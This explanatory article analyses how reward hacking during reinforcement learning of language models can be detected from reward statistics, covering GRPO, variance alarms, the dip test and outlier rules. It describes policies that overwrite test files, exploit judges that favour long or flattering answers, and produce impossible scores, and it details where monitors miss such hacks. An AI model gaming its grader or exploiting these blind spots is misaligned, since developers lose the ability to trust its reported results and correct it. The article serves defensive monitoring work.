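# Detecting Reward Hacking from the Distribution of Rewards During Reinforcement Learning

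## Rewards, reward hacking and what a detector has to decide

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A program or a second model scores the system's attempts at a task, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, where a computer can often check the result. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and systems sometimes find ways to raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

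The direct way to catch reward hacking is to read the attempts, but a training run can produce hundreds of thousands of them, some very long. The scores are already saved, and analyzing them takes almost no extra work. A developer can average them, measure their spread, look for odd values and compare this week's with last week's, in the hope that the scores change noticeably when a system begins to cheat.

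The problem persists in better models. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the industry has no general solution. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking during training gets harder as models advance. Outside tests find large differences between models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are for finished models, and rates during training may be quite different.

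### The training loop

The policy is the system being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible action or, for a language model, to each possible next piece of text. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single sampled answer from a question-answering model or a whole session of commands and file edits by a coding agent.

In each training step, the training software draws some prompts, the policy produces several episodes for each prompt, a grader gives every episode a number (its reward), and the algorithm updates the policy. All the episodes in one step make up the batch, and those that share a prompt make up a group. Batch and group sizes vary between experiments. *DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024) reports 64 answers per question. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic programming problems with 48 prompts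 per step and 16 episodes per prompt, which gives 48 × 16 = 768 rewards per step, a convenient number for worked examples.

A reward means little to the algorithm until it has something to compare the reward with. If every episode on an easy prompt scores 1, nothing distinguishes the better attempts from the worse. The algorithm therefore works with the advantage, an episode's reward relative to some baseline. Episodes with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the other episodes in the group:

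A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the episode's reward, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread around the mean. When the grader scores only the final outcome, GRPO gives every token (word fragment) in the episode this same advantage. If an agent takes forty sensible steps and then cheats, the update strengthens the sensible steps and the cheating equally.

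Suppose 4 of the 16 episodes in a group score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, with 16 as the divisor, is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one episode succeeds, the mean falls to 0.0625, the standard deviation falls to 0.242, and the success gets an advantage of 3.87. In general, when a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If all 16 episodes score the same, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations use a very small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

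Some practitioners don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the division favours questions whose answers vary little in correctness, but that without it, a question with a few correct answers among many wrong ones counts for less. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source library, describes an option that turns the division off. The choice matters for reward hacking because the single success in sixteen may be a cheat, and the division very strongly reinforces a cheat that occurs in only one episode.

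A detector needs the raw rewards rather than GRPO's advantages. Within any group whose rewards are not all equal, GRPO normalises the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the policy is doing. This removes most of the information a statistician would want to examine.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

In a coding task, for example, the policy might have to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. The grader runs a file of tests in the project folder and returns 1 if they all pass. In one episode, the policy writes a correct function. In another, it fails to write one and instead replaces every check in the test file with a line that always succeeds. Both episodes get a reward of 1.

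The grader's number is the proxy reward, the score that training maximises. The true reward measures how well the episode did the intended task, and here it is 1 for the first episode and 0 for the second. Developers seldom have the true reward during training, because obtaining it would require careful human review or a second set of tests that the policy cannot access. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places test rewriting among the hacks that act on the environment, separate from those that exploit a judge's preference for long or flattering answers. It attributes all of these hacks to compression, in which the grader reduces many requirements to one number, so very different behaviours end up with the same score. The two episodes above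 have identical scores, so any evidence of such a hack in the rewards has to come from how often each value occurs, in which groups, and when.

The formal definitions concern whole policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if two policies exist such that the second has the higher expected proxy reward and the lower expected true reward. The paper proves that, when every stochastic policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless. The theorem makes no assumption about how training proceeds, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in a given run. But developers can't count on designing a useful proxy that is unhackable, which is part of the case for detectors.

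*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than a base policy had. For example, a policy might solve 20% of its coding tasks before training, then afterwards solve 30% honestly and overwrite the tests on another 50%. Its proxy reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its true reward from 0.2 to 0.3. Under this definition, with the untrained policy as the base, no reward hacking has occurred, because its true reward rose. Yet half of its episodes are cheats, and a developer would surely want to know. For monitoring, the more useful quantity is the hack rate, h, the share of episodes in a batch that earn their reward by a hack, which is 0.5 in this example.

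### What a training run records

Training software logs at least the mean reward of each step. Hugging Face's library also logs the standard deviation over the full batch, the mean and standard deviation for each separate reward function, and the share of samples in groups where every reward is the same. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a library for training image-generating and similar models, lists a different measure of spread, the standard deviation within each group averaged over the groups. The "reward standard deviation" on one dashboard may therefore be calculated differently from the one on another.

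The logged maximum can also hide a single episode with an unusually high reward. Trinity-RFT's *Monitor Metrics Reference* describes software that first averages the episodes on each task and then takes the mean, maximum and minimum over tasks. In its worked example, three tasks have two episodes each, and the task averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.90. The logged maximum is 0.90, although one episode scored 0.95. The effect is much larger with 16 episodes per task, where a single reward of 1 among fifteen zeros gives a task average of 0.0625.

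Summaries by environment also matter because the mean over a whole batch can hide a large change in one environment. An environment is a family of tasks with its own tools and its own grader, and a large run mixes many of them. Suppose 4 of the 48 prompts in a step come from an environment whose test file the policy can edit, and the success rate there rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0. The mean over the whole batch rises by only 0.8 × 4/48, or about 0.07, which is easy to miss.

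All of these summaries can be computed from the individual rewards if the log also records each reward's step, prompt and environment. A run of 1,000 steps with 768 rewards per step produces 768,000 numbers, which take up only a few megabytes, so there is no need to save space by keeping only the average.

What a detector can learn from the rewards depends heavily on the kind of reward. Sun and colleagues used two kinds on the same programming problems. Their default was pass/fail, which gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. For some experiments they switched to the fraction of tests passed, which can also take values between 0 and 1. They switched because their starting model never solved certain problems, even in 128 tries. Under pass/fail, every group of attempts at those problems scored all zeros, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Partial credit gave it something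 to learn from.

In a batch of pass/fail rewards, each reward is one or zero, so the share of ones, p, completely describes their distribution. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which tells a detector nothing beyond the mean, and the maximum is 1 whenever anything passes. Beyond p, a detector can use only how the ones are distributed across prompts, environments and steps. Continuous rewards, such as the fraction of tests passed or the rating from a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), can also bunch together, split into two clusters or include a value far above the rest. Many of the diagnostics that look promising for continuous rewards depend on these patterns, so they add no information when the reward is pass/fail.

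### Detection as a hypothesis test

A detector computes a score from some rewards and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In statistical terms this is a hypothesis test, and the vocabulary is short:

- The null hypothesis is the unremarkable explanation, which stands until the data make it implausible.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that set off the alarm.
- Recall is the share of hacking cases that set off the alarm.
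- Precision is the share of alarms that come from hacking cases.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Say a detector examines 200 training steps, 20 of which contain hacking. It raises an alarm on 15 of those 20 and on 9 of the 180 clean steps. Its recall is 75%, its false positive rate is 5%, and its precision is 15/24, or 62.5%. AUROC can't be calculated from these counts because it requires the detector's scores and isn't tied to a single threshold. Each case in this example is a step, but it could also be an episode, a group or an entire run, and 75% recall over episodes means something very different from 75% recall over runs.

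A developer wants to test the null hypothesis that no reward hacking is occurring (h = 0). Rewards alone offer no direct way to do this, because the log does not record h. The usual detector instead estimates what normal rewards look like from a baseline period earlier in training, and tests the null hypothesis that current rewards come from the same distribution.

That hypothesis is false in every healthy training run, because training is meant to change the policy so that rewards go up. Suppose the success rate was 0.30 in the baseline period and legitimate learning has since raised it to 0.40. If the 768 rewards of a step were independent, the standard error of their mean (its typical chance deviation) would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 768), or about 0.017, and the rise would be six standard errors. They are not independent, since the 16 episodes on a hard prompt tend to fail together. With a correlation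 of 0.3 between episodes in the same group, the 768 rewards carry about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the standard error grows to 0.039. The rise is still 2.6 standard errors, enough for a conventional test to reject the null. The test correctly detects a change, but it is wrong to infer hacking from that change, and more data makes the false alarm more certain.

Hacking can also increase without changing the reward distribution. If a policy starts overwriting the tests on problems it used to solve honestly, it still gets a reward of 1 on them, so the null hypothesis of no change can stay true while h rises. A comparison with the baseline period also won't reveal a hack that was already common then.

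A better null hypothesis would be that rewards have changed only as honest learning would change them. Testing it requires knowing how honest learning changes rewards, and the change isn't always gradual. After a warm-up on partial credit, one model that Sun and colleagues trained spent about 450 steps with fewer than 1% of its programs passing every test. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They attribute the jump to the model discovering the key strategy for that family of problems. A detector that assumed steady progress would have given its strongest alarm at that jump.

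## Spread and shape of rewards within a batch

A hack often earns a higher reward than doing the task as intended. Just after a policy finds one, most episodes in a batch still earn ordinary rewards and a few earn much higher ones, so the rewards spread out and may form two clusters. rlwatch, an open-source Python library for monitoring reinforcement learning runs, looks for both patterns. According to its documentation page *Reward hacking proxy*, the library by default ignores the first 50 steps and uses the variance of the rewards over the next 20 as a fixed baseline. It issues a warning if a later step's variance exceeds 3 times the baseline, and a critical alert if it exceeds 6 times. If the developer also supplies individual rewards, the library collects up to 200 of them and tests whether they form more than one cluster.

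The page gives no measurements of how often either rule catches a hack or raises a false alarm, but arithmetic shows when the rules can work.

### The variance of a mixed batch

Suppose a share h of the episodes in a batch are hacks. The honest rewards have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the hacked rewards have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the gap between the two means is Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The mean of the whole batch is then μ₀ + hΔ. The honest mean lies hΔ below it and the hacked mean lies (1 − h)Δ above it. Squaring these two distances and weighting each by its share of the episodes gives

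(1 − h)(hΔ)² + h((1 − h)Δ)² = h(1 − h)Δ²

This is the variance that comes from having two clusters. Adding the variance inside each cluster gives the variance of the batch:

V(h) = (1 − h)σ₀² + hσ₁² + h(1 − h)Δ²

The last term is zero when none or all of the episodes are hacks. For example, suppose honest rewards have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and hacked rewards have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05. The gap between the means is 0.4, and the baseline variance is 0.01.

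| Hack rate | Mean reward | Variance | Variance / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.0172 | 1.72 |
| 16% | 0.56 | 0.0303 | 3.03 |
| 48% | 0.69 | 0.0463 | 4.63 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.0296 | 2.96 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.0105 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

An alarm set at 3 times the baseline variance sounds only while the hack rate is between about 16% and 80%. The variance peaks at about 4.6 times baseline, so an alarm set at 6 times never sounds. Once the hack rate reaches 100%, the variance is a quarter of baseline, and a developer who first looks then would see a policy that seems to have become more consistent.

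The variance alarm can go off only if the clusters are far enough apart. If both have standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the variance peaks at 1 + (Δ/σ)²/4 times baseline. The hack must raise the reward by at least 2.8 standard deviations to triple the variance, and by at least 4.5 to multiply it by six. A flattering phrase that raises a reward model's rating by one standard deviation can't increase the variance by more than 25%, however many answers contain it. If every answer gradually becomes a little more flattering, no second cluster forms, and the whole distribution moves up without spreading out. rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* notes that slow hacking may not make the variance spike, and the library has a separate rule for a drifting mean.

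A few hacks in the baseline period can also prevent the warning. If 4% of the episodes were already hacks when rlwatch measured its baseline, the baseline in this example would be 0.0158 instead of 0.01. The highest variance the batch can reach would then be only 2.9 times baseline, so rlwatch would never issue a warning.

Variance does detect rare, high-reward hacks better than the mean. In the same example, a hack rate of 1% raises the mean by 0.004, which is about one standard error for 768 independent rewards. It raises the variance by 15%, or about three standard errors if the honest rewards follow a normal distribution. The variance is more sensitive because squaring gives a lot of weight to the few rewards far from the mean. A threshold of 3 times baseline would miss this increase, but a threshold low enough to catch it would also respond to small changes in the variance of the honest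 rewards, which need not stay constant while the policy learns.

The bigger problem is that the formula applies to any two kinds of episode. If the policy learns a legitimate technique that raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and uses it in a growing share of episodes, the variance takes the same values as in the table. A rise in variance is evidence that the batch contains two populations, but a developer still has to find out what distinguishes them.

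### Pass/fail rewards

When the reward is pass/fail, the two clusters are the zeros and the ones, and the variance formula reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the episodes pass. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, for a simplified version of GRPO, the updates are also largest at that success rate, so a developer should expect high variance in the most productive phase of training without reward hacking.

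If an honest policy improves from a 2% success rate to 50%, the variance rises from 0.0196 to 0.25, a roughly 13-fold increase. With its default settings, rlwatch would issue a warning at a success rate of 6.3% and a critical alert at 13.6%. The abrupt jump that Sun and colleagues observed was more extreme. The success rate started below 1%, so by the time it passed 50%, the variance was at least 25 times its earlier level.

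The rule has the opposite problem if the policy is already fairly good during the baseline period, because no hack can then raise the variance enough to set off the alarm. The variance, p(1 − p), can't exceed 0.25, so it can't triple from a baseline success rate between about 9% and 91%, or rise sixfold from one between about 4% and 96%.

rlwatch's documentation recommends a higher multiplier for sparse 0/1 rewards. For pass/fail rewards, though, changing the multiplier only changes the success rate at which the alarm sounds. Starting from 2%, a multiplier of 10 moves the warning from a success rate of 6.3% to one of 27%, and a multiplier of 13 turns it off. A developer might as well set an alarm on the success rate itself.

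*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives figures for a known hack in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check. The experiments used GRPO for 20 short rounds, each with 2 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, on a model that already exploited its tests. The share of responses that the tests accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Accepted but incorrect responses grew from 39% of the total to 97%. The variance of the reward, p(1 − p) where p is the share accepted, fell from 0.212 to 0.006, a factor of about 36. In a second experiment with a different starting model, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%, and the variance fell by a factor of 13.

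In both experiments, an alarm for collapsing variance would have gone off, while one for exploding variance would not have. However, the alarm for collapsing variance would also go off whenever a policy reached a 99% success rate without reward hacking.

### Spread within groups and between prompts

The variance of a batch combines differences between attempts at the same prompt with differences between prompts. If all groups are the same size, the two parts add up exactly:

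batch variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Take a batch of pass/fail rewards in which half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Overall, half the episodes pass, so the batch variance is 0.25. Within each group the variance is about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the other 0.16 comes from the difference between easy and hard prompts. If every prompt had a 50% success rate, the batch variance would still be 0.25, but nearly all of it would lie within groups. So although the batch variance of pass/fail rewards adds nothing to the mean, the way it divides into these two parts does. (With 16 episodes per group, chance alone moves about a sixteenth of the within-group variance into the variance of the group means.)

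Now suppose the policy learns to overwrite the tests, and does so in half of its episodes on every prompt. The success rate rises to 95% on easy prompts and 55% on hard ones. The variance within groups rises from 0.09 to about 0.15, and the variance between prompts falls from 0.16 to 0.04 because a hack that works on any prompt makes difficulty matter less. Honest learning often reduces the variance between prompts too, since easy prompts have little room for improvement. These variances can't distinguish the hack from honest learning, because an honest policy that reached 95% and 55% would produce exactly the same ones.

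When the reward is a sum of several components, the spread of each component can show which one GRPO will mostly respond to. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO's advantage favours the reward functions with the highest variance, which makes training on several objectives vulnerable to hacking. Suppose that, within a group, a correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a style score has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are uncorrelated, style accounts for 97% of the variance of their sum, so an episode's advantage depends almost entirely on style. A developer can see this imbalance in the log before any hack appears and can rescale the components, as *MO-GRPO* proposes.

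*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that hacking can't be detected from a single proxy score, because the policy is improving by that score. Its method rates responses along several dimensions and tracks how the variance is distributed among them. When one dimension begins to dominate, the method adjusts the dimensions' weights and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. It depends on the model that rates the responses, which can be wrong about qualities it never learned to judge.

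### Groups with no spread

With pass/fail rewards, a group has zero variance, and gives GRPO nothing to learn from, when all n of its episodes pass or all n fail. If the episodes are independent and each passes with probability p, the probability of such a uniform group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For 16 episodes, this is 0.003% when p is 0.5, 19% when p is 0.9 and 85% when p is 0.99. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while these groups come to dominate the batch, so their share is worth logging.

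In honest training, the share of responses with zero advantage tends to rise as the policy masters its tasks. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a program that checked only the final answer, and the share rose from about 40% to 69%. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) plots the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards for agents that operate phone apps. The groups were widely scattered before training, but afterwards they clustered at low standard deviations, most heavily where the mean reward was close to 1.

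A hack that takes over completely has the same effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced the answer checker with a language model that graded the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first 300 steps, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems reached 44.0%. Then the answers became much longer, because the grader gave long answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the mean reward climbed to the maximum of 1.0. By then the policy was producing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

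If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m). A mean of 1.0 therefore requires every reward to be 1, which leaves no spread within groups. This happens whether the model reaches that mean by hacking the reward or by mastering the task.

Practitioners tend to use these statistics to diagnose problems other than reward hacking. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) logged the within-group spread and the share of uniform groups at every step while training three models on grade-school mathematics. The share grew during training, most visibly for a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. They treat this as a sign that the policy is concentrating on fewer responses, and look for hacking by comparing the training reward with the reward on held-out problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on failed training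 runs, recommends checking group variance when the reward is stuck at zero. When the reward rises but evaluation results fall, it recommends first checking the separate reward components and auditing the policy's behaviour.

The share of uniform groups would be more informative if dashboards separated groups where every episode passes from groups where every episode fails. Hugging Face's library counts them together. Suppose every episode fails in 60% of the groups from a difficult environment, and the policy then finds a hack that makes all of those episodes pass. The logged share stays at 60%. Separate counts would show those groups switching from all-fail to all-pass, which ought to prompt someone to read a few episodes. The switch wouldn't prove hacking, since the same switch happened in the honest run by Sun and colleagues.

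When every episode in a group fails the main task, a small secondary reward can still push training in the wrong direction. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this failure in agents that received a sparse reward for success and a small extra reward, with a weight of 0.1, based on prediction. In groups where every episode failed, the rewards differed only by tiny amounts in the extra reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned these differences into advantages as large as 5 to 9. The policy therefore drifted towards familiar, predictable situations and succeeded less often, which produced more failing groups, until every group failed. A detector that looked only for a sharp rise in raw variance would have missed this collapse, because the rewards that drove it were almost equal.

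Some training methods also remove uniform groups before updating the policy. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO resamples these groups and how GRESO skips prompts it predicts will be uninformative. If the software computes reward statistics after this filtering, fully hacked prompts disappear from the log. Suppose the policy hacks 32 of 64 prompts every time and passes 40% of its episodes on the rest. The pass rate is 70% across all 64 prompts, but about 40% among the groups left after filtering. Developers who want to monitor rewards therefore have to save them before the filter runs.

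### The dip test

Variance measures how far apart the rewards are, but one wide cluster can have the same variance as two narrow ones. Hartigan and Hartigan introduced the dip test in 1985 to tell whether a sample comes from a distribution with a single peak (a unimodal distribution). rlwatch uses this test for its second rule.

The test starts from the empirical distribution function, Fₙ(x), which is the share of the n rewards that are no greater than x. Its graph is a staircase from 0 to 1. For a unimodal distribution the corresponding curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, the curve is steep through the first, nearly flat across the gap and steep again through the second. The test looks for the unimodal curve G that comes closest to the staircase, and the dip is the largest vertical distance that remains between them:

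D = min over unimodal G of max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|

*Z-Dip* (2025) describes the dip as the smallest change that would make the observed distribution unimodal. The dip can't exceed 0.25, the value for two equally common rewards with nothing in between. *critband* (2026) notes that the test doesn't require choosing how much to smooth the data, which makes it convenient to run automatically.

The test compares the batch's dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely. *Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (2020) reports that the uniform distribution tends to give larger dips than other unimodal distributions, so it is the most cautious comparison. The test rejects unimodality at the 5% level if the batch's dip is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. When honest rewards have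 a bell-shaped distribution, the test falsely rejects unimodality much less often than 5% of the time, but this caution also makes a real second cluster harder to detect.

A rejection means the rewards probably came from a distribution with more than one peak. It does not show which episodes belong to which cluster, or whether either cluster consists of hacks.

The power of the test, its chance of rejecting a single peak when there are really two, depends heavily on the number of rewards. In the example with honest rewards around 0.5 and hacks around 0.9, the dip of the underlying distribution is about 0.014 at a hack rate of 10%, 0.033 at 20% and 0.064 at 50%. With 200 rewards, the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.034, so the test would usually miss the hack at 10%, detect it perhaps half the time at 20% and nearly always detect it at 50%. With all 768 rewards from a step, the threshold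 falls to about 0.017 and the hack is easy to detect at 20%. With the 16 rewards of a single group, the threshold is roughly 0.1, and the test can easily miss the hack even at 50%.

Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to merge the peaks in the data, may do better than the dip test. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) says that Silverman's test has more power in moderate to large samples. But the best test depends on the shape of the data. In simulations with small samples, *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) found that none of three properly calibrated methods was clearly best. In one of the test distributions, only one method clearly detected a small second peak, the kind a rare hack would produce.

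Running any of these tests at every step can also produce many false rejections, up to about 50 in 1,000 tests on unimodal rewards at the 5% level. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) applies the dip test to many variables and divides the significance level to allow for the number of tests. For 1,000 steps, the same approach would lower a 5% level to 0.005%, which would further reduce the power to detect a small cluster. rlwatch's default level is 5%, and its documentation suggests 1% or 0.1% for stricter detection. Without the optional diptest package, rlwatch uses an approximation that its documentation calls unreliable in borderline cases.

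### Two clusters without a hack

The dip test assumes continuous data. *Correlated orientations of the axes of large quasar groups on Gpc scales* (2022), an astronomy paper that uses the test, describes it as a test of "the unimodality of continuous data". Pass/fail rewards violate this assumption as badly as possible. A unimodal curve can jump at its peak but has to be continuous everywhere else, so it can match the jump in the staircase at 0 or the one at 1, but not both. The closest it can get is half the height of the smaller jump, which makes the dip

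D = min(p, 1 − p) / 2

With 200 rewards and a threshold of 0.034, the test rejects whenever the success rate is between about 7% and 93%. Nearly every run with pass/fail rewards is in that range at some point, and a rejection there shows only that some attempts passed and others failed.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily solve this. If the reward is the fraction of 10 tests passed, it has 11 possible values. Even if all 11 are equally common, so that there are no clusters, each jump in the staircase is 1/11 high. The dip is then at least half of that, about 0.045, and 200 rewards are enough for the test to reject unimodality. The three-level grades that Tan and colleagues used would cause the same false alarm whenever at least two of the grades were common. A developer should check how many distinct values the reward takes before using the dip test.

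Reward models give continuous scores, but differences between prompts can still create clusters. Suppose honest answers score around 0.3 on half the prompts and around 0.8 on the other half, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. The batch will have two clear peaks without any hacking. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward from the rewards for its attempts removes the difference between prompts, and the developer can then pool the results from all prompts to get a large enough sample. This works if honest and hacked attempts occur on the same prompts. If the policy hacks every attempt at some prompts and none at the others, the subtraction also removes the evidence of hacking, and the pooled results look like one ordinary cluster.

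Reward scores for responses to a single prompt can form two clusters before reinforcement learning begins. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) examined 1,024 responses to each of several grade-school mathematics problems, all from a model trained only on example answers. For each problem, the reward model's scores formed two bell-shaped clusters, and the pattern appeared with all three reward models tested. The paper suggests that the pattern may arise because reward models learn by separating preferred answers from rejected ones. A developer can at least run the dip test on the starting model to check whether two clusters are normal for a particular grader.

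Pooling rewards from several steps can also create clusters. Suppose each step has only 20 rewards, so a buffer of 200 covers ten steps. Halfway through, the policy learns to put its answers in the format the grader expects, and the mean reward jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, while the standard deviation within each step stays at 0.05. Every step has a single peak, but the buffer contains 100 rewards around 0.3 and 100 around 0.7, so the test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak. If the mean instead rises steadily over the ten steps, the pooled rewards form a broad plateau close to the uniform distribution, which the test uses as its reference for a single peak. The test then seldom rejects, whether the rise came from learning or from hacking.

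Larger batches remove this effect, since 200 rewards can then come from one step. But with 16 episodes per prompt, and rewards stored group by group, 200 rewards cover only 12 or 13 prompts, so a few unusually easy prompts can form a second peak.

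## Outliers, rare episodes and heavy tails

A hack that occurs in one episode out of a thousand barely changes the mean or variance of a batch, and it is far too rare for the dip test to detect. But if the hack earns an unusual reward, a developer can search for that single episode. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents a suite of detectors for systems that play games or control simulated robots. One detector flags scores outside limits computed from medians and quartiles. Another uses Isolation Forest, a machine-learning method, to look for unusual combinations of several statistics.

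### Limits from medians and quartiles

Flagging any reward more than a few standard deviations above the mean works badly in small samples, because an extreme reward also raises the mean and the standard deviation. Among 16 rewards, none can be more than √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations above the mean, however large it is, so a limit of 4 would never flag anything.

The median and the quartiles hardly move when a few rewards are extreme. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from the median:

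MAD = median of |r − m|, where m is the median reward

The rewards 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 5.0 have a median of 0.5. Their distances from the median are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 4.5, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.1. A rule that flags rewards more than 3 MADs from the median allows rewards from 0.2 to 0.8, so it flags the 5.0.

The quartile rule works similarly. A quarter of the rewards are below Q1, a quarter are above Q3, and the interquartile range (IQR) is Q3 − Q1. The rule flags rewards below Q1 − 3·IQR or above Q3 + 3·IQR, limits called fences. Shihab and colleagues' detector uses both the MAD and the fences.

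The MAD rule flags far more honest episodes than the upper fence does. If honest rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the MAD is 0.67σ, so median ± 3 MAD flags every reward more than about 2σ from the median. That is 4.3% of honest episodes, or 33 in a step of 768. Many statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to σ for normal data and cuts the false alarms to 2 per step. The upper fence is 4.7σ above the median. An honest reward exceeds it about once in a million episodes, or roughly once in a run of 1,000 steps.

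A strict limit also misses more hacks. Suppose again that honest rewards have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and hacked rewards have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05. The hack rate is 1%, or about 8 hacks per step, and the developer has computed the limits from a clean baseline period.

| Rule | Upper limit | Honest episodes above it, per step | Hacks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median + 3 MAD | 0.70 | 16 | over 99% |
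| Median + 3 × 1.4826 MAD | 0.80 | 1 | 98% |
| Q3 + 3·IQR | 0.97 | under 0.001 | 7% |

The fence misses 93% of the hacks, even though their average reward is four standard deviations above the honest mean. The scaled MAD does very well here, but the example assumes that honest rewards are normally distributed.

### Honest episodes outside the limits

Honest rewards may have a much longer upper tail. Rewards for making a program faster might be roughly exponentially distributed, with many small improvements and a few large ones. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, Q1 is 0.29, Q3 is 1.39 and the upper fence is 4.68. A fraction e^(−4.68), or 0.9%, of rewards exceed the fence, which is 7 honest episodes in a step of 768. Median + 3 MAD flags 91 episodes per step, or 45 with the scale factor. Both rules flag the best honest attempts, which training ought to reinforce.

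The rules fail when most rewards are zero. If 90% of the rewards are zero, the median and both quartiles are zero, so the MAD and the IQR are zero too. Both upper limits are then zero, and the detector flags all 77 successes in the step.

With pass/fail rewards, the fences flag every success when the success rate is below 25% and every failure when it is above 75%. Between those rates, they flag nothing, because the IQR is 1 and the upper fence is 4.

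### Hacks inside the limits

When rewards are capped, the upper fence can be higher than the maximum reward. If the maximum is 1, Q1 is 0.4 and Q3 is 0.7, a fence set three interquartile ranges above Q3 is at 1.6, so no hack can exceed it. A hack can also earn an ordinary reward. If it raises the scores of some attempts from 0.1 to 0.6, and honest attempts often score 0.6, none of the hacked rewards looks unusual.

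A common hack can shift the limits enough to escape detection, an effect statisticians call masking. The limits in the table above come from a clean baseline period. If the developer computes them from the current batch instead, the scaled MAD rule catches 97% of the hacks at a hack rate of 1%, 80% at 10%, fewer than a fifth at 20% and almost none at 30%.

Limits set from a baseline period avoid masking but go out of date. If honest learning raises the mean reward from 0.5 to 0.7, about 16% of honest episodes, or roughly 120 per step, exceed the old limit of 0.80.

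Episodes without hacking can eventually become the outliers. In the GRPO experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* where test acceptance reached 99.4%, the fences would have flagged nothing at the start. At the end, they would have flagged only the 0.6% of responses that failed the tests, even though nearly all the others were hacks.

### Scores that honest work cannot reach

An outlier is convincing evidence when no legitimate solution could have earned its score. Suppose a policy is rewarded for speeding up a program, and the runtime recorded in one episode is shorter than the time the computer needs to read the input. The developer can recognise this as impossible from that single episode, without a baseline. Shihab and colleagues list impossible scores among the signs of reward tampering, meaning direct interference with the reward. A bug in the grader could also produce an impossible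 score, but that is also a good reason to stop the run and investigate.

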